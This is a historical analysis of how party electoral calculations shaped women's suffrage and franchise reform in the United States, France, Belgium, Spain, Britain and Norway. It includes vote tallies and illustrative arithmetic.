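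In *How Movements Win* (2001), McCammon, Campbell and colleagues studied state suffrage movements from 1866 to 1919. They count 29 states where suffragists won significant voting rights before the Nineteenth Amendment. They argue that women's changing place in society created "gendered opportunities". As more women entered universities, the professions and civic organisations, the idea of women voting became less strange to the men who would decide on suffrage.

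The researchers used event history analysis, which estimates how conditions in a state affect its chance of adopting women's suffrage in a given year, if it has not already done so. For example, if forty states have no women's suffrage at the start of a year and two adopt it, the rate for that year is 5 percent. A researcher can then check whether the rate is higher in states with, say, more women lawyers or more third-party legislators. The method uses data from years when no state adopted suffrage as well as years when some did.

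McCammon and colleagues found that gendered opportunities helped suffragists to win. According to McConnaughy's summary of their work, instability and conflict in party politics helped too. The two findings are compatible, but with so few states it is hard to separate causes that rose together. Women's education and professional work were increasing in the same decades that suffrage spread, and neighbouring states influenced one another. A place where women were entering the professions may also have had a stronger suffrage movement, so attitudes and organisation could both explain why suffrage succeeded there.

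*Votes For Women* (Moehling and Thomasson, 2020) reviewed studies that tried to separate the competing explanations and concluded that no single theory accounts for women's suffrage in the United States. It also points out that state barriers restricted Black women's voting until the Voting Rights Act of 1965. A state could therefore give women the legal right to vote while still keeping many of them from the polls.

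### Evidence that would separate the two accounts

The timing of reform is consistent with both McConnaughy's and Teele's explanations. Suffrage stalled in the states between 1896 and 1910. McConnaughy could explain this by the collapse of the Populists, the main third party pressing for reform, and Teele by weaker competition, since Republicans were winning much of the North and West comfortably. When suffrage began to spread again, both third-party pressure and the women's movement were growing. Progressives had also taken up women's suffrage as one of several reforms meant to give voters more control over politics.

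Results can also depend on how a study measures competition. If a third party takes ten seats from each side in a legislature of 60 Republicans and 40 Democrats, the new legislature has 50 Republicans, 30 Democrats and 20 third-party members. Competition has increased if it is measured by the largest party's share of seats, which fell from 60 to 50 percent, but not if it is measured by the Republicans' lead over the Democrats, which is still 20 seats. A study that uses the largest party's share could therefore find that competition leads to suffrage when the effect comes mainly from the third party.

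To separate the explanations, one would want evidence more like this:

| Evidence | If parties wanted women's votes | If parties feared losing existing voters |
|---|---|---|
| Private letters and party meetings | Politicians discuss which party women will support | Politicians discuss farm, union or third-party voters who may leave |
| Legislators who vote yes | They belong to a threatened party that expects to do well among women | They come from either party and depend on an organised group that wants suffrage |
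| The suffrage movement | It needs broad support among women | It can be small if it has money, skill and useful allies |
| A third party collapses while major-party races stay close | Support for suffrage continues | Support fades unless another group takes up the demand |

A party-line vote on suffrage does not by itself show that a party was seeking new voters. McConnaughy points out that a group demanding suffrage may be tied to one party, so its pressure can also produce a party-line vote.

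States with close major-party races but weak third parties would be especially useful test cases. Connecticut, New York, New Jersey and Indiana were all closely contested in presidential elections in the 1880s, and none gave women full voting rights before 1917. This is evidence that competition alone was not enough. It is weaker evidence against Teele's argument, which also requires a strong suffrage movement, because New York's movement was much larger by the time it succeeded.

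The two accounts may both be right about different periods. In the 1890s most suffrage organisations were small, and in Colorado an alliance with voters who already had power seems to have mattered more than a promise of women's votes. By 1917 New York had a mass movement that could plausibly promise to mobilise women after it won. Both accounts are harder to apply to Wyoming in 1869, which had neither a mass movement nor an organised group of men demanding suffrage.

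The distinction also became less sharp as more states gave women the vote. By the 1916 presidential election, women could vote for president in twelve states. A national politician who supported a federal amendment could be trying to win over women who did not yet have the vote, but could also be responding to women in Colorado or California who did.

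## Fear of a rival's voters: women's suffrage in Europe

Partisan calculation can also lead a party to refuse a group the vote because it fears how the group would use it. Refusing is much easier than granting, because changing the law requires enough seats to pass the reform, while blocking a change may take only one chamber or a third of the seats. A party can also refuse on a weaker forecast of how the group will vote, since it can drop its opposition later but can rarely take back the vote once it is granted.

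In France, Belgium and Spain, the parties that most feared women's votes were anticlerical parties of the left and centre, which had usually supported wider suffrage for men. Their principles favoured women's suffrage, but they expected women to vote for their rivals, so these countries help show whether principle or electoral calculation mattered more.

### Why French Radicals expected women to follow the Church

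French men had voted regardless of wealth since 1848. The Radicals, a moderate party despite their name, were strongest in small towns and became France's most powerful party in the early twentieth century. They regarded the Catholic Church as the Republic's main enemy, and in 1905 they helped separate Church and state.

They also believed that the Church had kept its influence over women after losing it over many men. McMillan, a historian of modern France, traces the most famous version of this belief to the historian Jules Michelet, who attacked priests' power over women through the confessional. The belief had some basis, since women went to mass more often than men and many women had been educated in convents.

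Some politicians thought they had seen the danger first-hand. Verjus (2000), in *Entre principes et pragmatisme*, retells a story from Jules Jeanneney, a senator and the mayor of a village in eastern France. Jeanneney let the whole village, women included, vote on moving the date of its annual festival. Opinion favoured the change until, on the day of the vote, the priest declared from the pulpit that it would offend Saint Christopher. The women then voted against it as a bloc. A saint's day is about the most favourable subject a priest could have, so the vote is weak evidence of how women would vote in a general election. But Jeanneney became president of the Senate in 1932 and kept women's suffrage off its agenda until the war.

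American politicians often assumed that wives would vote like their husbands. Verjus found only one reference to husbands' influence in the French Senate's 1922 debate, and another senator answered it with a sarcastic "count on that!"

Opponents also stressed how many men had died in the war. Alexandre Bérard, who led the Senate's opposition, warned that women now outnumbered men by 1.7 or 1.8 million and could outvote them. But the surplus hardly matters by itself. In a district where 5,300 of 10,000 men vote Radical and 10,000 women gain the vote, the Radicals need just over 47 percent of the women to keep their majority, assuming everyone votes. If 11,500 women gain the vote, they need 47.4 percent. With or without the surplus, the Radicals could lose if their support were six points lower among women than among men.

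### One bill in two chambers

On 20 May 1919 the Chamber of Deputies voted 344 to 97 to let women vote and stand in all elections on the same terms as men. (The Assemblée nationale, the Chamber's successor, gives the result as 329 to 95.) The next day Émile Combes told the Democratic Left, which he led and which included most Radical senators, to reject the bill. Bérard's committee then held the bill until after that year's elections, and the Senate did not debate it until November 1922.

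| | Chamber, May 1919 | Senate, November 1922 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Equal political rights for women | Whether to discuss the bill clause by clause |
| For | 344 | 134 |
| Against | 97 | 156 |
| Left and centre-left | Socialists for, Radicals divided | Over 60 percent against |
| Conservatives | Supplied much of the majority | 70 percent for |

The women's suffrage bill passed the Chamber with votes from Socialists, conservative republicans, some Radicals and parties of the right, according to *The “Clerical Peril” and Radical Opposition to Female Voters in France*, a chapter of Teele's book. Many Radicals and nearly every member of the cabinet voted against it. In the Senate, the bill would have passed if twelve opponents had changed sides.

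Radical senators said the two chambers disagreed so sharply because the deputies had never sincerely supported women's suffrage, and had voted for the most sweeping bill available knowing the Senate would kill it. The historians Steven Hause and Anne Kenney later adopted this explanation. The alleged tactic resembles that of American legislators who voted for suffrage while counting on a referendum to defeat it.

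Verjus checked the claim against the 58 men who were deputies in 1919 and senators by 1922. Seven of them had voted for the bill in the Chamber and then against it in the Senate. Verjus reports this as 12 percent of the group, but it is about a quarter of those who had voted yes, the only ones who could have been bluffing. Among the Democratic Left, the share was nearly half. Even if a quarter of the bill's 344 supporters in the Chamber had voted no instead, it would still have passed by about 258 to 183. Some Radicals were probably bluffing, but that can't explain the whole majority.

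Verjus's own explanation is that deputies and senators had different responsibilities. Deputies could vote for a principle because the Senate would have the last word, while senators had to think about the consequences. The votes of the same 58 men cast some doubt on this too. Eight of them moved the other way, from no to yes, so joining the Senate did not make the group more hostile overall. As deputies, they had already been more hostile than the Chamber as a whole. Fewer than half of them had supported the bill there, compared with 78 percent of all who voted. The local councillors who dominated Senate elections seem to have chosen a different kind of politician.

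The Radicals also had more to protect in 1922. They had done badly in the elections of November 1919, which gave the right a majority in the Chamber, but they were still strong in the Senate.

### Electoral fear and the Radicals' other reasons

In *Political Cleavages and Opposition to Female Voters in France, 1918-1944*, Teele (2016) points out that Radicals supported other reforms but opposed women's suffrage, while many of their conservative opponents supported it. Teele takes this as a sign that the Radicals' opposition was strategic. But Radicals gave plenty of other reasons for their position, and some of them may have been sincere.

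In his report for the Senate committee, Bérard made a wide range of arguments against women's suffrage. He wrote that women's hands were made for kissing rather than for holding ballot papers, that women lacked political education, that most of them did not want the vote, and that their work was at home. He also wrote that most Frenchwomen had a Catholic mentality, that some departments might never again elect a republican deputy if women could vote, and that the committee did not want to seal the Republic's tomb.

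Conservatives in the Senate were much friendlier to women's suffrage than Radicals were. If a low opinion of women had been the main cause of opposition, conservatives should have been at least as hostile. Bérard had also voted to let women sit on the labour courts that settled disputes between workers and employers, where no party could lose a parliamentary seat. Verjus noticed that senators laughed at the jokes about women but became serious when the debate reached how women would vote. Even supporters of the bill generally accepted that women would vote against the Radicals.

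Some women also accepted this partisan reasoning. In *Forging the Franchise*, Teele argues that where political divisions were deep enough, suffragists who believed in the vote in principle sometimes worked against getting it. Their opposition is hard to attribute to contempt for women.

The suffragist Cécile Brunschvicg answered Bérard point by point in *Le Suffrage des femmes*, by Buisson, Rebour and colleagues (1920). If priests had so much influence over women, she argued, it was because no one else had bothered to talk to women about politics. She predicted that every party would start trying once women could vote. This is a good argument about the long run, but it might not have reassured a senator who expected to lose the next election.

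Brunschvicg also asked why Bérard did not propose taking the vote from Catholic men. Electoral fear alone does not adequately explain why Radicals tolerated the votes of practising Catholic men, who also supported the right. They did so partly because these men already had the vote and could defend it. But Radicals also readily assumed that devout men had their own political opinions, while devout women followed their confessors. This prejudice made the forecast that women would vote for the right seem more certain than it was, and a good enough reason to exclude half of the adult population.

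Jean Bon, a deputy who had supported the 1919 bill, remarked in the same collection that prominent Catholic deputies had fought it. They presumably disliked the idea of women in politics more than they wanted the electoral advantage that women's votes were expected to bring the Church. The Radicals' fear was still real, but this opposition suggests that the right's support in 1922 was fairly new. Pope Benedict XV had come out in favour of women's suffrage in 1919, which made it acceptable for Catholics to change their minds but gave Radicals another reason to keep opposing it.

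By the 1930s the arguments had shifted. *René Héry, portrait d'un antisuffragiste* (Bouglé-Moalic, 2022) studies a Radical senator who wrote the committee's report for the 1932 debate. Héry was one of the few speakers who still mentioned the clerical danger. He also predicted that women would vote for the extremes, that real women would not vote at all, and that if all women did vote, they would take power and provoke men into revolution. He thought the vote would make women masculine and men effeminate.

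These predictions can't all be right, and a man who offers all of them has probably made up his mind for some other reason. Bouglé-Moalic thinks Héry feared social change in general, but also concludes from dozens of similar speeches that opponents were sincerely afraid for the Republic, and that the rise of fascism and of far-right leagues in France revived this fear. The Radicals had trouble distinguishing the Republic's survival from their own, and like the American Republicans of 1869, they could defend both with the same vote.

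In 1936 French deputies voted unanimously for women's suffrage. By then a yes vote carried very little political risk, since everyone knew the Senate would block it. Charles de Gaulle's provisional government in Algiers gave women the vote by decree in April 1944, when there was no Senate to stop it.

### Belgium's two-thirds rule

Belgian politics was also divided over the Church, but Belgium's Catholics had a single large party, which had governed alone since 1884. Its majority depended partly on plural voting, which from 1893 gave extra votes to some men with families, property or education. Liberals and Socialists wanted one vote for each man.

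According to the Sénat de Belgique's *Suffrage universel pur et simple* (2019), the Belgian constitution of 1831 never said that voters had to be men, because nobody thought it necessary. Few nineteenth-century Catholic politicians would have objected to excluding women. They became interested in women's suffrage when they began to fear losing plural voting, which gave landowners more votes than poor men. They thought Catholic women's votes might make up for the loss.

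The Liberals drew the same conclusion and resisted women's suffrage. According to a document of Belgium's Chambre des représentants, the Liberal deputy Georges Lorand warned that if women could vote, the confessor would be the real voter, with as many votes as he had female penitents.

The Socialists had a harder choice, since their programme of 1894 demanded the vote for both sexes. In 1902 they wanted an alliance with the Liberals to win equal votes for men, but the Liberals would not accept women's suffrage as part of it, so the Socialists put it aside. Catholics could then embarrass them by proposing women's suffrage, which the Socialists still claimed to support. Some Catholics hoped to gain women's votes and others mainly hoped to split the opposition, and the same speech for women's suffrage could serve both purposes.

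After the First World War, Belgium's parties struck a bargain that gave all men over 21 one vote each in 1919. Catholics had asked for women's suffrage in return, but only a few women gained the national vote: those the occupiers had imprisoned for patriotic acts, and the widows, or in some cases the widowed mothers, of men killed in the war. In 1920 nearly all women gained the vote in local elections.

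Belgium's anticlerical parties were willing to give women the vote in local elections but not national ones. They risked less this way, because local elections did not decide who governed the country. A belief that women were unfit for politics would not explain the distinction, since anyone who held it should also have objected to women choosing the council of Brussels or Antwerp.

The revised constitution allowed parliament to extend the national vote to women by an ordinary law, but only with two-thirds of the votes cast. After the election of 1921, the Socialists held 68 of the 186 seats in the lower house. If all of them voted no and everyone else voted yes, the bill would get only 118 of the 124 votes it needed. The Socialists kept more than a third of the seats until 1939. They were never unanimous, but most Liberals were also opposed, so the bill could be blocked without every Socialist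 vote.

Meanwhile, the debate over principle largely ended. When two deputies proposed letting women vote in provincial elections, a report to the Chambre des représentants recorded that none of the five groups of members who examined the bill still disputed women's right to vote. Their disagreements were about other issues. Even so, most women could not vote in provincial or national elections before 1949.

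Women's suffrage took longer to settle in Belgium than in France after the Second World War. Belgians were divided over whether King Leopold III, whom many people blamed for his conduct under the occupation, should return to the throne. The Catholics, reorganised as the Christian Social Party, wanted him back, which gave his opponents a new reason to worry about women's votes. Women were still not given the vote for the election of February 1946.

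The election gave the Christian Social Party 92 of the 202 seats and the Socialists 69. When the two formed a government the next year, they had 161 seats and needed at most 135 for a two-thirds majority. Parliament passed the law in March 1948. The Socialists may have come to think the exclusion indefensible, particularly as women in France and Italy were now voting. They also needed their Catholic partners to govern. Whatever the Socialists' reasons, the two-thirds requirement meant that parties that had disagreed for decades about who would gain had to agree before the law could pass. If a simple majority had been enough, it might have passed much earlier.

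### Spain in 1931

Spain became a republic in April 1931 and elected an assembly in June to write a constitution. Women could stand for election but not vote. Saupin (2022), in *L’entrée au Parlement des premières députées de la Seconde République espagnole*, studies the three women who won seats: Clara Campoamor, Victoria Kent and Margarita Nelken. Only Campoamor and Kent had taken their seats by 1 October, when the assembly decided whether women should vote on the same terms as men.

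Both were lawyers who believed in equality, but Kent, a Radical Socialist, asked the assembly to postpone women's suffrage. She argued that most women had not yet had time to see what the Republic could do for them and their children, and might vote to destroy it. She did not claim that women lacked the ability to vote. Kent admitted that she was giving up an ideal, and said she would have taken a different view if most Spanish women had been factory workers or university students.

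Campoamor, who belonged to the Radical Party (a separate party from Kent's), replied that a democracy could not make a right depend on how people would use it. She argued that women paid taxes and obeyed the laws, that nobody had asked men to prove they were good republicans before they voted, and that people learned to use freedom by having it. She predicted that women shut out of the Republic would look for their rights elsewhere, either from another dictatorship or from communism. This was shrewd, since the dictator Miguel Primo de Rivera had granted some women a local vote in 1924, though no local elections followed.

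Kent and Campoamor disagreed partly about principle and partly about what would make women hostile. Kent thought the danger was letting them vote too early, while Campoamor thought it was making them wait.

Campoamor won by 161 votes to 121, with about 40 percent of the deputies absent or abstaining. Several parties voted against what they might have been expected to believe:

| Party or group | General outlook | How most of those voting voted |
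|---|---|---|
| Radicals | Secular and republican | Against, though Campoamor was a member |
| Radical Socialists | Strongly for equality and secular reform | Against |
| Republican Action | Secular and reformist | Against |
| Catholic right | Traditional on women's role | For |
| Socialists | For equality | For, with some important exceptions |

The Socialists are the best evidence that principle could win over electoral calculation. Many of them shared Kent's fears, and one of their leaders, Indalecio Prieto, left the chamber calling the result a stab in the back for the Republic. Yet most of the Socialists who voted supported women's suffrage. They may have hoped that working women would eventually vote Socialist, but supporting the reform was a considerable risk for a party in government.

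The Radicals had tried to keep women's suffrage reversible. One of their deputies, Rafael Guerra del Río, proposed leaving it to ordinary law instead of guaranteeing it in the constitution, so that parliament could grant it at once and withdraw it if women voted with the priests. Few politicians have been so frank about wanting that option. The formal models describe a very similar problem, in which a party's willingness to admit new voters depends on whether it can undo the decision.

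Opponents tried again on 1 December, with a proposal to keep women out of national elections until they had voted in local ones. It failed by only 131 votes to 127. Much of the Catholic right had walked out in October over the constitution's treatment of the Church, so women's suffrage survived without many of the votes of the people it was supposed to help. (The right won the next election, in 1933, but whether women's votes were the reason is another question.)

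### Britain's Liberals between two rivals

Not everyone expected women to vote for the right. In Geneva, conservatives who opposed a suffrage bill in 1921 associated it with Bolshevism and thought left-wing parties would win women's votes, according to a history by the Canton de Genève. In Britain, expectations depended on which women would get the vote, and this put the Liberals, who came to power in December 1905, in a difficult position.

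Only about 60 percent of British men could vote, and most of those men qualified as the legal occupiers of a home. If women could vote on the same terms, nearly all who qualified would be widows and unmarried women with homes of their own, because a married couple's home normally counted as the husband's. Liberals feared that these women would be well off and Conservative. But if the law also gave the vote to working men's wives, or to all adults, the new voters might prefer the young Labour Party.

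| Proposal | Women admitted, roughly | What worried Liberals |
|---|---|---|
| Women who were householders themselves | 1 million | Propertied women would vote Conservative |
| Householders and householders' wives | 6 million | Less partisan danger, but more resistance to so large a change |
| All adults | More than 10 million | Poor voters of both sexes might turn to Labour |

A cross-party committee of MPs tried to get round this with a Conciliation Bill limited to the first group. The Commons gave it a second reading by 299 votes to 189 in 1910, and a new version passed the same stage by 255 to 88 in 1911. The government did not give either bill time to go further.

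David Lloyd George, the chancellor of the exchequer, favoured women's suffrage but spoke against the bill. In September 1911 he wrote privately to the Liberal chief whip that it would add hundreds of thousands of votes to the Conservative side. He wanted the party either to enfranchise working men's wives as well or to leave women's suffrage alone. The letter, written before the decision, is direct evidence of partisan calculation.

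The forecast may have been wrong. In 1904 the Independent Labour Party, a socialist group within the Labour movement, surveyed women who could already vote in local elections and classed about 82 percent of them as working class. The party supported women's suffrage, so it had an interest in this result, but the Liberals do not seem to have had better figures.

The prime minister, H. H. Asquith, opposed women's suffrage on any terms. His party's dilemma helped him because he did not have to defeat the Liberal MPs who supported suffrage as long as they could not agree on a bill. A leader with no strong views might have found a compromise, while Asquith might have blocked reform even if women had been certain to vote Liberal.

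A simple electoral explanation does not fit the Conservatives well. They were expected to gain from a limited bill, and their leaders Arthur Balfour and Andrew Bonar Law were sympathetic, yet many of their MPs voted against it. Some thought women did not belong in politics. Others expected a million women voters to soon become ten million. They resembled the elite in Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model, which rejects a change it would like because of what may follow.

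### The pact of 1912

In March 1912 the Conciliation Bill lost its second reading by 222 votes to 208. Militant suffragettes had just smashed windows in central London, which gave wavering MPs an excuse to oppose it. Irish Nationalists, who needed Asquith's government to survive long enough to give Ireland its own parliament, also turned against the bill.

The National Union of Women's Suffrage Societies, the largest suffrage organisation, had always kept to lawful methods and had supported candidates of any party who favoured women's suffrage, many of them Liberals. The vote convinced the National Union's leaders that an MP's support was of little use if his party's leader opposed women's suffrage.

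Labour had made a firmer promise at its January conference, resolving to accept no franchise bill that left women out. Some trade unionists, including the miners, were unhappy because the party might have to reject a bill that gave more working men the vote.

That summer the National Union set up an Election Fighting Fund to help Labour candidates, especially in seats where the Liberal opposed women's suffrage. The fund provided money and experienced organisers that Labour lacked. In return, the National Union got a way to hurt the Liberal government. Labour and the Liberals had largely avoided standing against each other since 1903, and an extra Labour candidate could let a Conservative win.

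The September 1912 by-election in Midlothian, Scotland, shows how this could work. The Conservative got 6,021 votes, the Liberal 5,989 and the Labour candidate 2,413. The Liberals would have held the seat if 33 of the Labour voters had backed them. Midlothian had many miners, so Labour might have done nearly as well without the suffragists, but Liberal managers could see how a few dozen contests like this would hurt them at a general election.

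The suffragists were using men who already had the vote to threaten a party, so they did not need to forecast how women would vote. McConnaughy describes the same strategy in the American states. It also fits Teele's argument that suffragists gained leverage from alliances with parties in competitive elections. Eleanor Rathbone and others in the National Union warned that each Liberal defeat brought a Conservative government closer, and that it might be no better.

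Asquith's government had promised that MPs could try to add women to a bill extending the vote to more men. In January 1913 the Speaker of the Commons indicated that such an amendment would change the bill too much for it to proceed, and the government withdrew the bill. The next general election, due by the end of 1915, might have been the pact's real test. But war broke out first, and a coalition government passed the limited women's suffrage of 1918.

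### Who was in office when women got the vote

Teele's count of 32 countries uses a dataset that classifies heads of government by ideology, and it shows a near-equal split between left, centre and right.

The overall split hides a regional difference. If leaders of the left, centre and right each presided over about eleven reforms, and the left presided over seven of the twelve in Latin America, then it presided over only about four of the twenty elsewhere. The centre and right presided over the rest, which is strong evidence against the idea that women had to wait for the left to take office before they could gain the vote.

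Teele goes further and says that conservatives were just as likely as others to preside over reform. The count can't quite support this, because it leaves out how long each side was in power. Suppose that, before women could vote, conservatives had governed for a combined 300 years across all these countries and the left for 50, and that each had presided over ten reforms. That would be one reform for every 30 years of conservative government and one for every five years of left-wing government, so the left would have been six times as likely to preside over reform in any given year in power.

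The head of government's party is also a poor guide to who wanted the reform. Belgium's prime minister in 1948 was the Socialist Paul-Henri Spaak, but the Catholics in his coalition had been asking for women's suffrage for decades. When Spain adopted its constitution in December 1931, the prime minister was Manuel Azaña, whose party, Republican Action, had mostly voted against women's suffrage. Britain's prime minister in 1918 was a Liberal who depended on Conservative support.

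The same problem arises in Chile. Conservatives there expected to benefit from women's votes, and some of their opponents expected the same. In 1922 the Chilean feminist Amanda Labarca worried in a letter that women would strengthen the clerical party. But Gabriel González Videla, the president who signed the national suffrage law in 1949, belonged to the anticlerical Radical Party. Counting that reform for the centre or the left would be accurate but would leave out the conservatives who had hoped for it.

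Québec is a province, so it is not in the count, but its history is more informative about motive. Liberal governments there resisted women's suffrage until the party lost power in 1936. The party's electoral prospects then changed much more than its ideology, and in opposition it promised women the vote. After winning the election of October 1939, the Liberals passed women's suffrage within six months, although the province's leading Catholic cardinal had spoken against it.

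## Admitting part of a group: thresholds, extra votes and boundaries

A party that expects to lose from a reform it cannot stop may still be able to choose its terms. It can admit only the part of a group it fears least, give extra votes to people it trusts more, or redraw constituency boundaries. If it regains the advantage, it can disenfranchise some voters. Llavador and Oxoby quote the political scientist Ruth Collier as saying that once reform was on the agenda in nineteenth-century Britain, the parties competed to shape it.

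Politicians usually defended such rules by saying that some people were fitter to vote than others, for example because they were older, paid taxes or had a settled home. Many politicians believed this. But conservative parties often hoped to attract the same people, so knowing that a rule helped the party that wrote it reveals little about why the party chose it. Better evidence comes from groups that met the stated standard but were likely to vote against the party, or that failed the standard but were likely to support the party.

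### Norway's income test

On 14 June 1907, Norway's parliament, the Storting, extended the national vote to women over 25 who could vote in local elections. All men already had the vote. To vote locally, a woman or her husband needed an income of 400 kroner a year in a town or 300 in the countryside, according to Labyrint, a magazine of UiT the Arctic University of Norway. About 300,000 women qualified, a little over half of those old enough.

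The Storting rejected suffrage for all women by about three to two and passed the limited version by 96 to 25, according to OUPblog's *Norway gives women partial suffrage*. If the same 121 members voted both times, about 48 of them supported suffrage for all women. Even if all 48 also supported the limited version, about 48 other members must have been willing to admit better-off women but not poor ones.

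Conservatives had an electoral reason to prefer the income test. When all men gained the local vote in 1901, many Conservatives had welcomed better-off women as a counterweight. The test kept out many of the women most likely to support Labour. According to 1911 government data reported by UiT, female servants earned an average of 206 kroner in the countryside and 395 in the towns, where the average was 5 kroner below the threshold.

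The test is hard to defend as a measure of a woman's own fitness. A shipmaster's wife in Tromsø could qualify without earning anything, while a servant who supported herself could not. A miner's wife might fail because her husband worked in another district and she couldn't document his income at home. Men faced no income test, but someone who sincerely wanted to limit the vote to taxpaying households could answer that the Storting had given up this principle for men in 1898 and could hardly take their votes back.

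The law's wording is also poor evidence of a party's design, because suffragists wrote it. According to the Storting's biography of Anna Rogstad, its first woman member, the National Association for Women's Suffrage submitted the income test as a fallback in case its main proposal failed. The association wanted to enfranchise at least some women, and Conservatives could accept the test because it excluded others. In 1913 the Storting gave women the vote on the same terms as men.

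### Britain's age limit

Britain's 1918 reform began because many men had lost their place on the electoral register by leaving home to fight, and the wartime coalition needed new rules before it could hold an election. The coalition referred the matter to a private conference of MPs and peers from all parties, chaired by the Speaker of the Commons.

The conference reported in January 1917 and recommended the vote for nearly all men over 21. Its members agreed by 15 votes to 6 that some women should vote, but rejected equal terms with men by 12 to 10. They proposed a minimum age for women of either 30 or 35 and left the choice to Parliament.

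In the wider bargain, Liberals and Labour got the vote for poorer men. Conservatives kept the university seats and a second vote for many businessmen, although nobody could now vote more than twice in a general election.

Under the Act, a woman could vote at 30 if she or her husband occupied a home, or other property worth £5 a year. About 8.4 million women qualified, alongside almost 13 million men.

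Teele's description of these women as older and wealthier is misleading about their wealth. Most working-class wives over 30 could vote, because a wife qualified through her husband's home. The property test mainly excluded live-in servants, lodgers in furnished rooms and grown daughters who lived with their parents. The Conciliation Bill of 1911 would have excluded most working men's wives, and Conservatives would probably have preferred a rule closer to that one if they could have chosen which women got the vote.

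The age limit mattered far more, and men of any party could agree on its purpose, which was to keep women a minority of the electorate. Women outnumbered men and would have been a majority of voters if they had gained the vote at 21. With the limit at 30, they were about 40 percent. This purpose explains why the conference could offer a choice between 30 and 35. Its members would have been unlikely to do so if they had believed that women's judgement matured at a particular age.

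The Act let servicemen vote at 19, so maturity can't explain why women had to be 30. Politicians praised women's work in the munitions factories as a reason for reform, but many of those women were under 30, so war work can't explain the limit either. The limit was certainly deliberate, but there is better evidence that it protected men's majority than that it protected any one party. The main suffrage organisation accepted the terms, much as Norway's had, because it doubted that Parliament would pass anything better.

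### A Conservative government removes it

In 1928 Stanley Baldwin's Conservative government gave women the vote at 21. This added about five million women to the electorate and made women the majority of voters. Opponents called it the "flapper vote", after the newspapers' stereotype of frivolous young women, although many of the new voters were over 30 and had previously failed the property test.

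Some of Baldwin's ministers were alarmed. Winston Churchill argued against the change, and Lord Birkenhead complained privately that the cabinet had gone mad. Others preferred a voting age of 25 for both sexes, but that would have taken the vote from young men, who had long been able to vote at 21.

Baldwin had said before the 1924 election that the Conservatives favoured equal political rights, and the home secretary, William Joynson-Hicks, promised them in the Commons in 1925. Labour had supported equal terms throughout. If the Conservatives had backed out, they would have left Labour the credit and given millions of women who already had the vote a reason to resent them. The bill passed its second reading by 387 votes to 10.

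This looks more like McConnaughy's programmatic enfranchisement, in which a party responds to existing voters, than like a party choosing new ones. The limited Act of 1918 had enfranchised many of those voters. A threshold can therefore fail in the long term, because the people it admits may help to remove it.

### Extra votes in Belgium

Belgium's parliament faced a much larger increase in the electorate. In 1892 only 136,775 of about six and a half million people could vote, according to *Party Politics in Belgium*. The Catholic government wanted to revise the constitution but lacked the two-thirds majority needed to do so alone.

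In April 1893 the Belgian Labour Party called a general strike for universal male suffrage, which the Electoral Reform Society's *Why did Belgium adopt proportional representation?* describes as unprecedented. Within days the lower house agreed on a compromise that would give every man a vote at 25, and some men two or three. *A Labor Victory*, a news cable in the Marlborough Express, called the extra votes for property a "counterpoise to universal suffrage". Labour accepted the reform as an instalment, told the strikers to go back to work, and said it would keep campaigning against plural voting.

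A history by the Belgian Senate sets out who got extra votes:

- Fathers aged 35 or over got one if they occupied a home on which they owed at least 5 francs in personal tax.
- Men of 25 or over got one if they owned a building worth 2,000 francs, or received 100 francs a year in interest.
- Men with educational qualifications could get two.

Nobody could have more than three votes. The electorate grew to 1,354,891 men with 2,085,605 votes between them. About 850,000 of these men had a single vote. They made up over 60 percent of the voters but had only about 40 percent of the votes.

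Take an imaginary district of 1,000 men, in roughly the same proportions, with one Socialist and one Catholic candidate:

| Votes per man | Men for the Socialist | Men for the Catholic | Socialist votes | Catholic votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 441 | 189 | 441 | 189 |
| 2 | 63 | 147 | 126 | 294 |
| 3 | 32 | 128 | 96 | 384 |
| Total | 536 | 464 | 663 | 867 |

The Liberal Jules Bara said in a speech that a Socialist candidate could have the support of most of the men and still lose by a wide margin. A document of the Chambre des représentants quotes the speech under a heading about government by a minority.

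A party gains from extra votes only if it can choose qualifications that its own supporters are more likely to meet, and the Belgian qualifications did not all favour one party. Extra votes for fathers and small owners probably suited the Catholics, who were strong in the countryside, while those for education would have helped many Liberals in the towns. The scheme makes more sense as a joint defence by the two older parties against the Socialists than as a Catholic device. The two parties did not benefit equally, however, and in 1894 the Catholics won 104 of the 152 seats, the Socialists 28 and the Liberals only 20.

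Belgian politicians also argued at length about fitness to vote. According to one argument in the records of the Senate's 1892–93 session, citizens were either capable or incapable. On this view, if the incapable voted without guidance, the result would be like throwing dice, and their votes for and against would cancel out.

Informed voters need extra votes only if the uninformed tend to make the same mistake, for instance because they all believe the same bad promise. Suppose instead that 1,000 people vote at random and another 200 are informed and divide 150 to 50. The random votes will typically leave a gap of around 30 one way or the other, so the informed majority of 100 nearly always decides the result. In Belgium in 1893, the mistake that most worried men of property was voting Socialist. Someone could sincerely favor extra votes on grounds of fitness, but that view rests on the same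 forecast of how people will vote as the partisan calculation, so the two are almost impossible to separate.

### Salisbury's price in 1884

Boundaries are easier to interpret, because moving one does not require anyone to say who is fit to vote.

In 1884 Gladstone's Liberal government proposed to extend household suffrage from the boroughs to the counties, which would add roughly two million voters, including many farm labourers and miners. The Conservatives could block the bill in the House of Lords. Their leader there, Lord Salisbury, had resigned over the 1867 reform when he was Lord Cranborne. He doubted that they could resist a wider franchise for long, but they could refuse to pass it until the government agreed to redistribute seats.

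The demand had a precedent in 1866, when, as McLean recounts, the dissident Liberal Earl Grosvenor moved to delay Gladstone's earlier bill until the government produced its plan for redistributing seats. Grosvenor lost by only five votes. Opponents then wanted to kill the whole reform, whereas Salisbury used the same demand to get better terms.

Salisbury left unusually direct evidence of his reasons. In an article that October, he used the 1880 election results to estimate that the Conservatives would lose 47 seats under the new franchise if the old boundaries stayed. He argued that the party had nothing to fear if seats were redistributed fairly. He published these figures partly to stiffen other Conservatives' resolve, so they may have been somewhat pessimistic. But he also wrote privately that reform without new boundaries would have finished the party as a political force for thirty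 years.

The leaders of the two parties settled the matter in private that November. The Lords would pass the wider franchise, and both parties would support a plan for seats that they had drawn up together:

1. Boroughs with fewer than 15,000 people lost their separate MPs and joined the surrounding county.
2. Most boroughs with between 15,000 and 50,000 people kept one MP.
3. The counties and the largest cities split into districts with one MP each.

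Some middle-sized towns kept two MPs, but more than 600 of the 670 seats were now in single-member districts.

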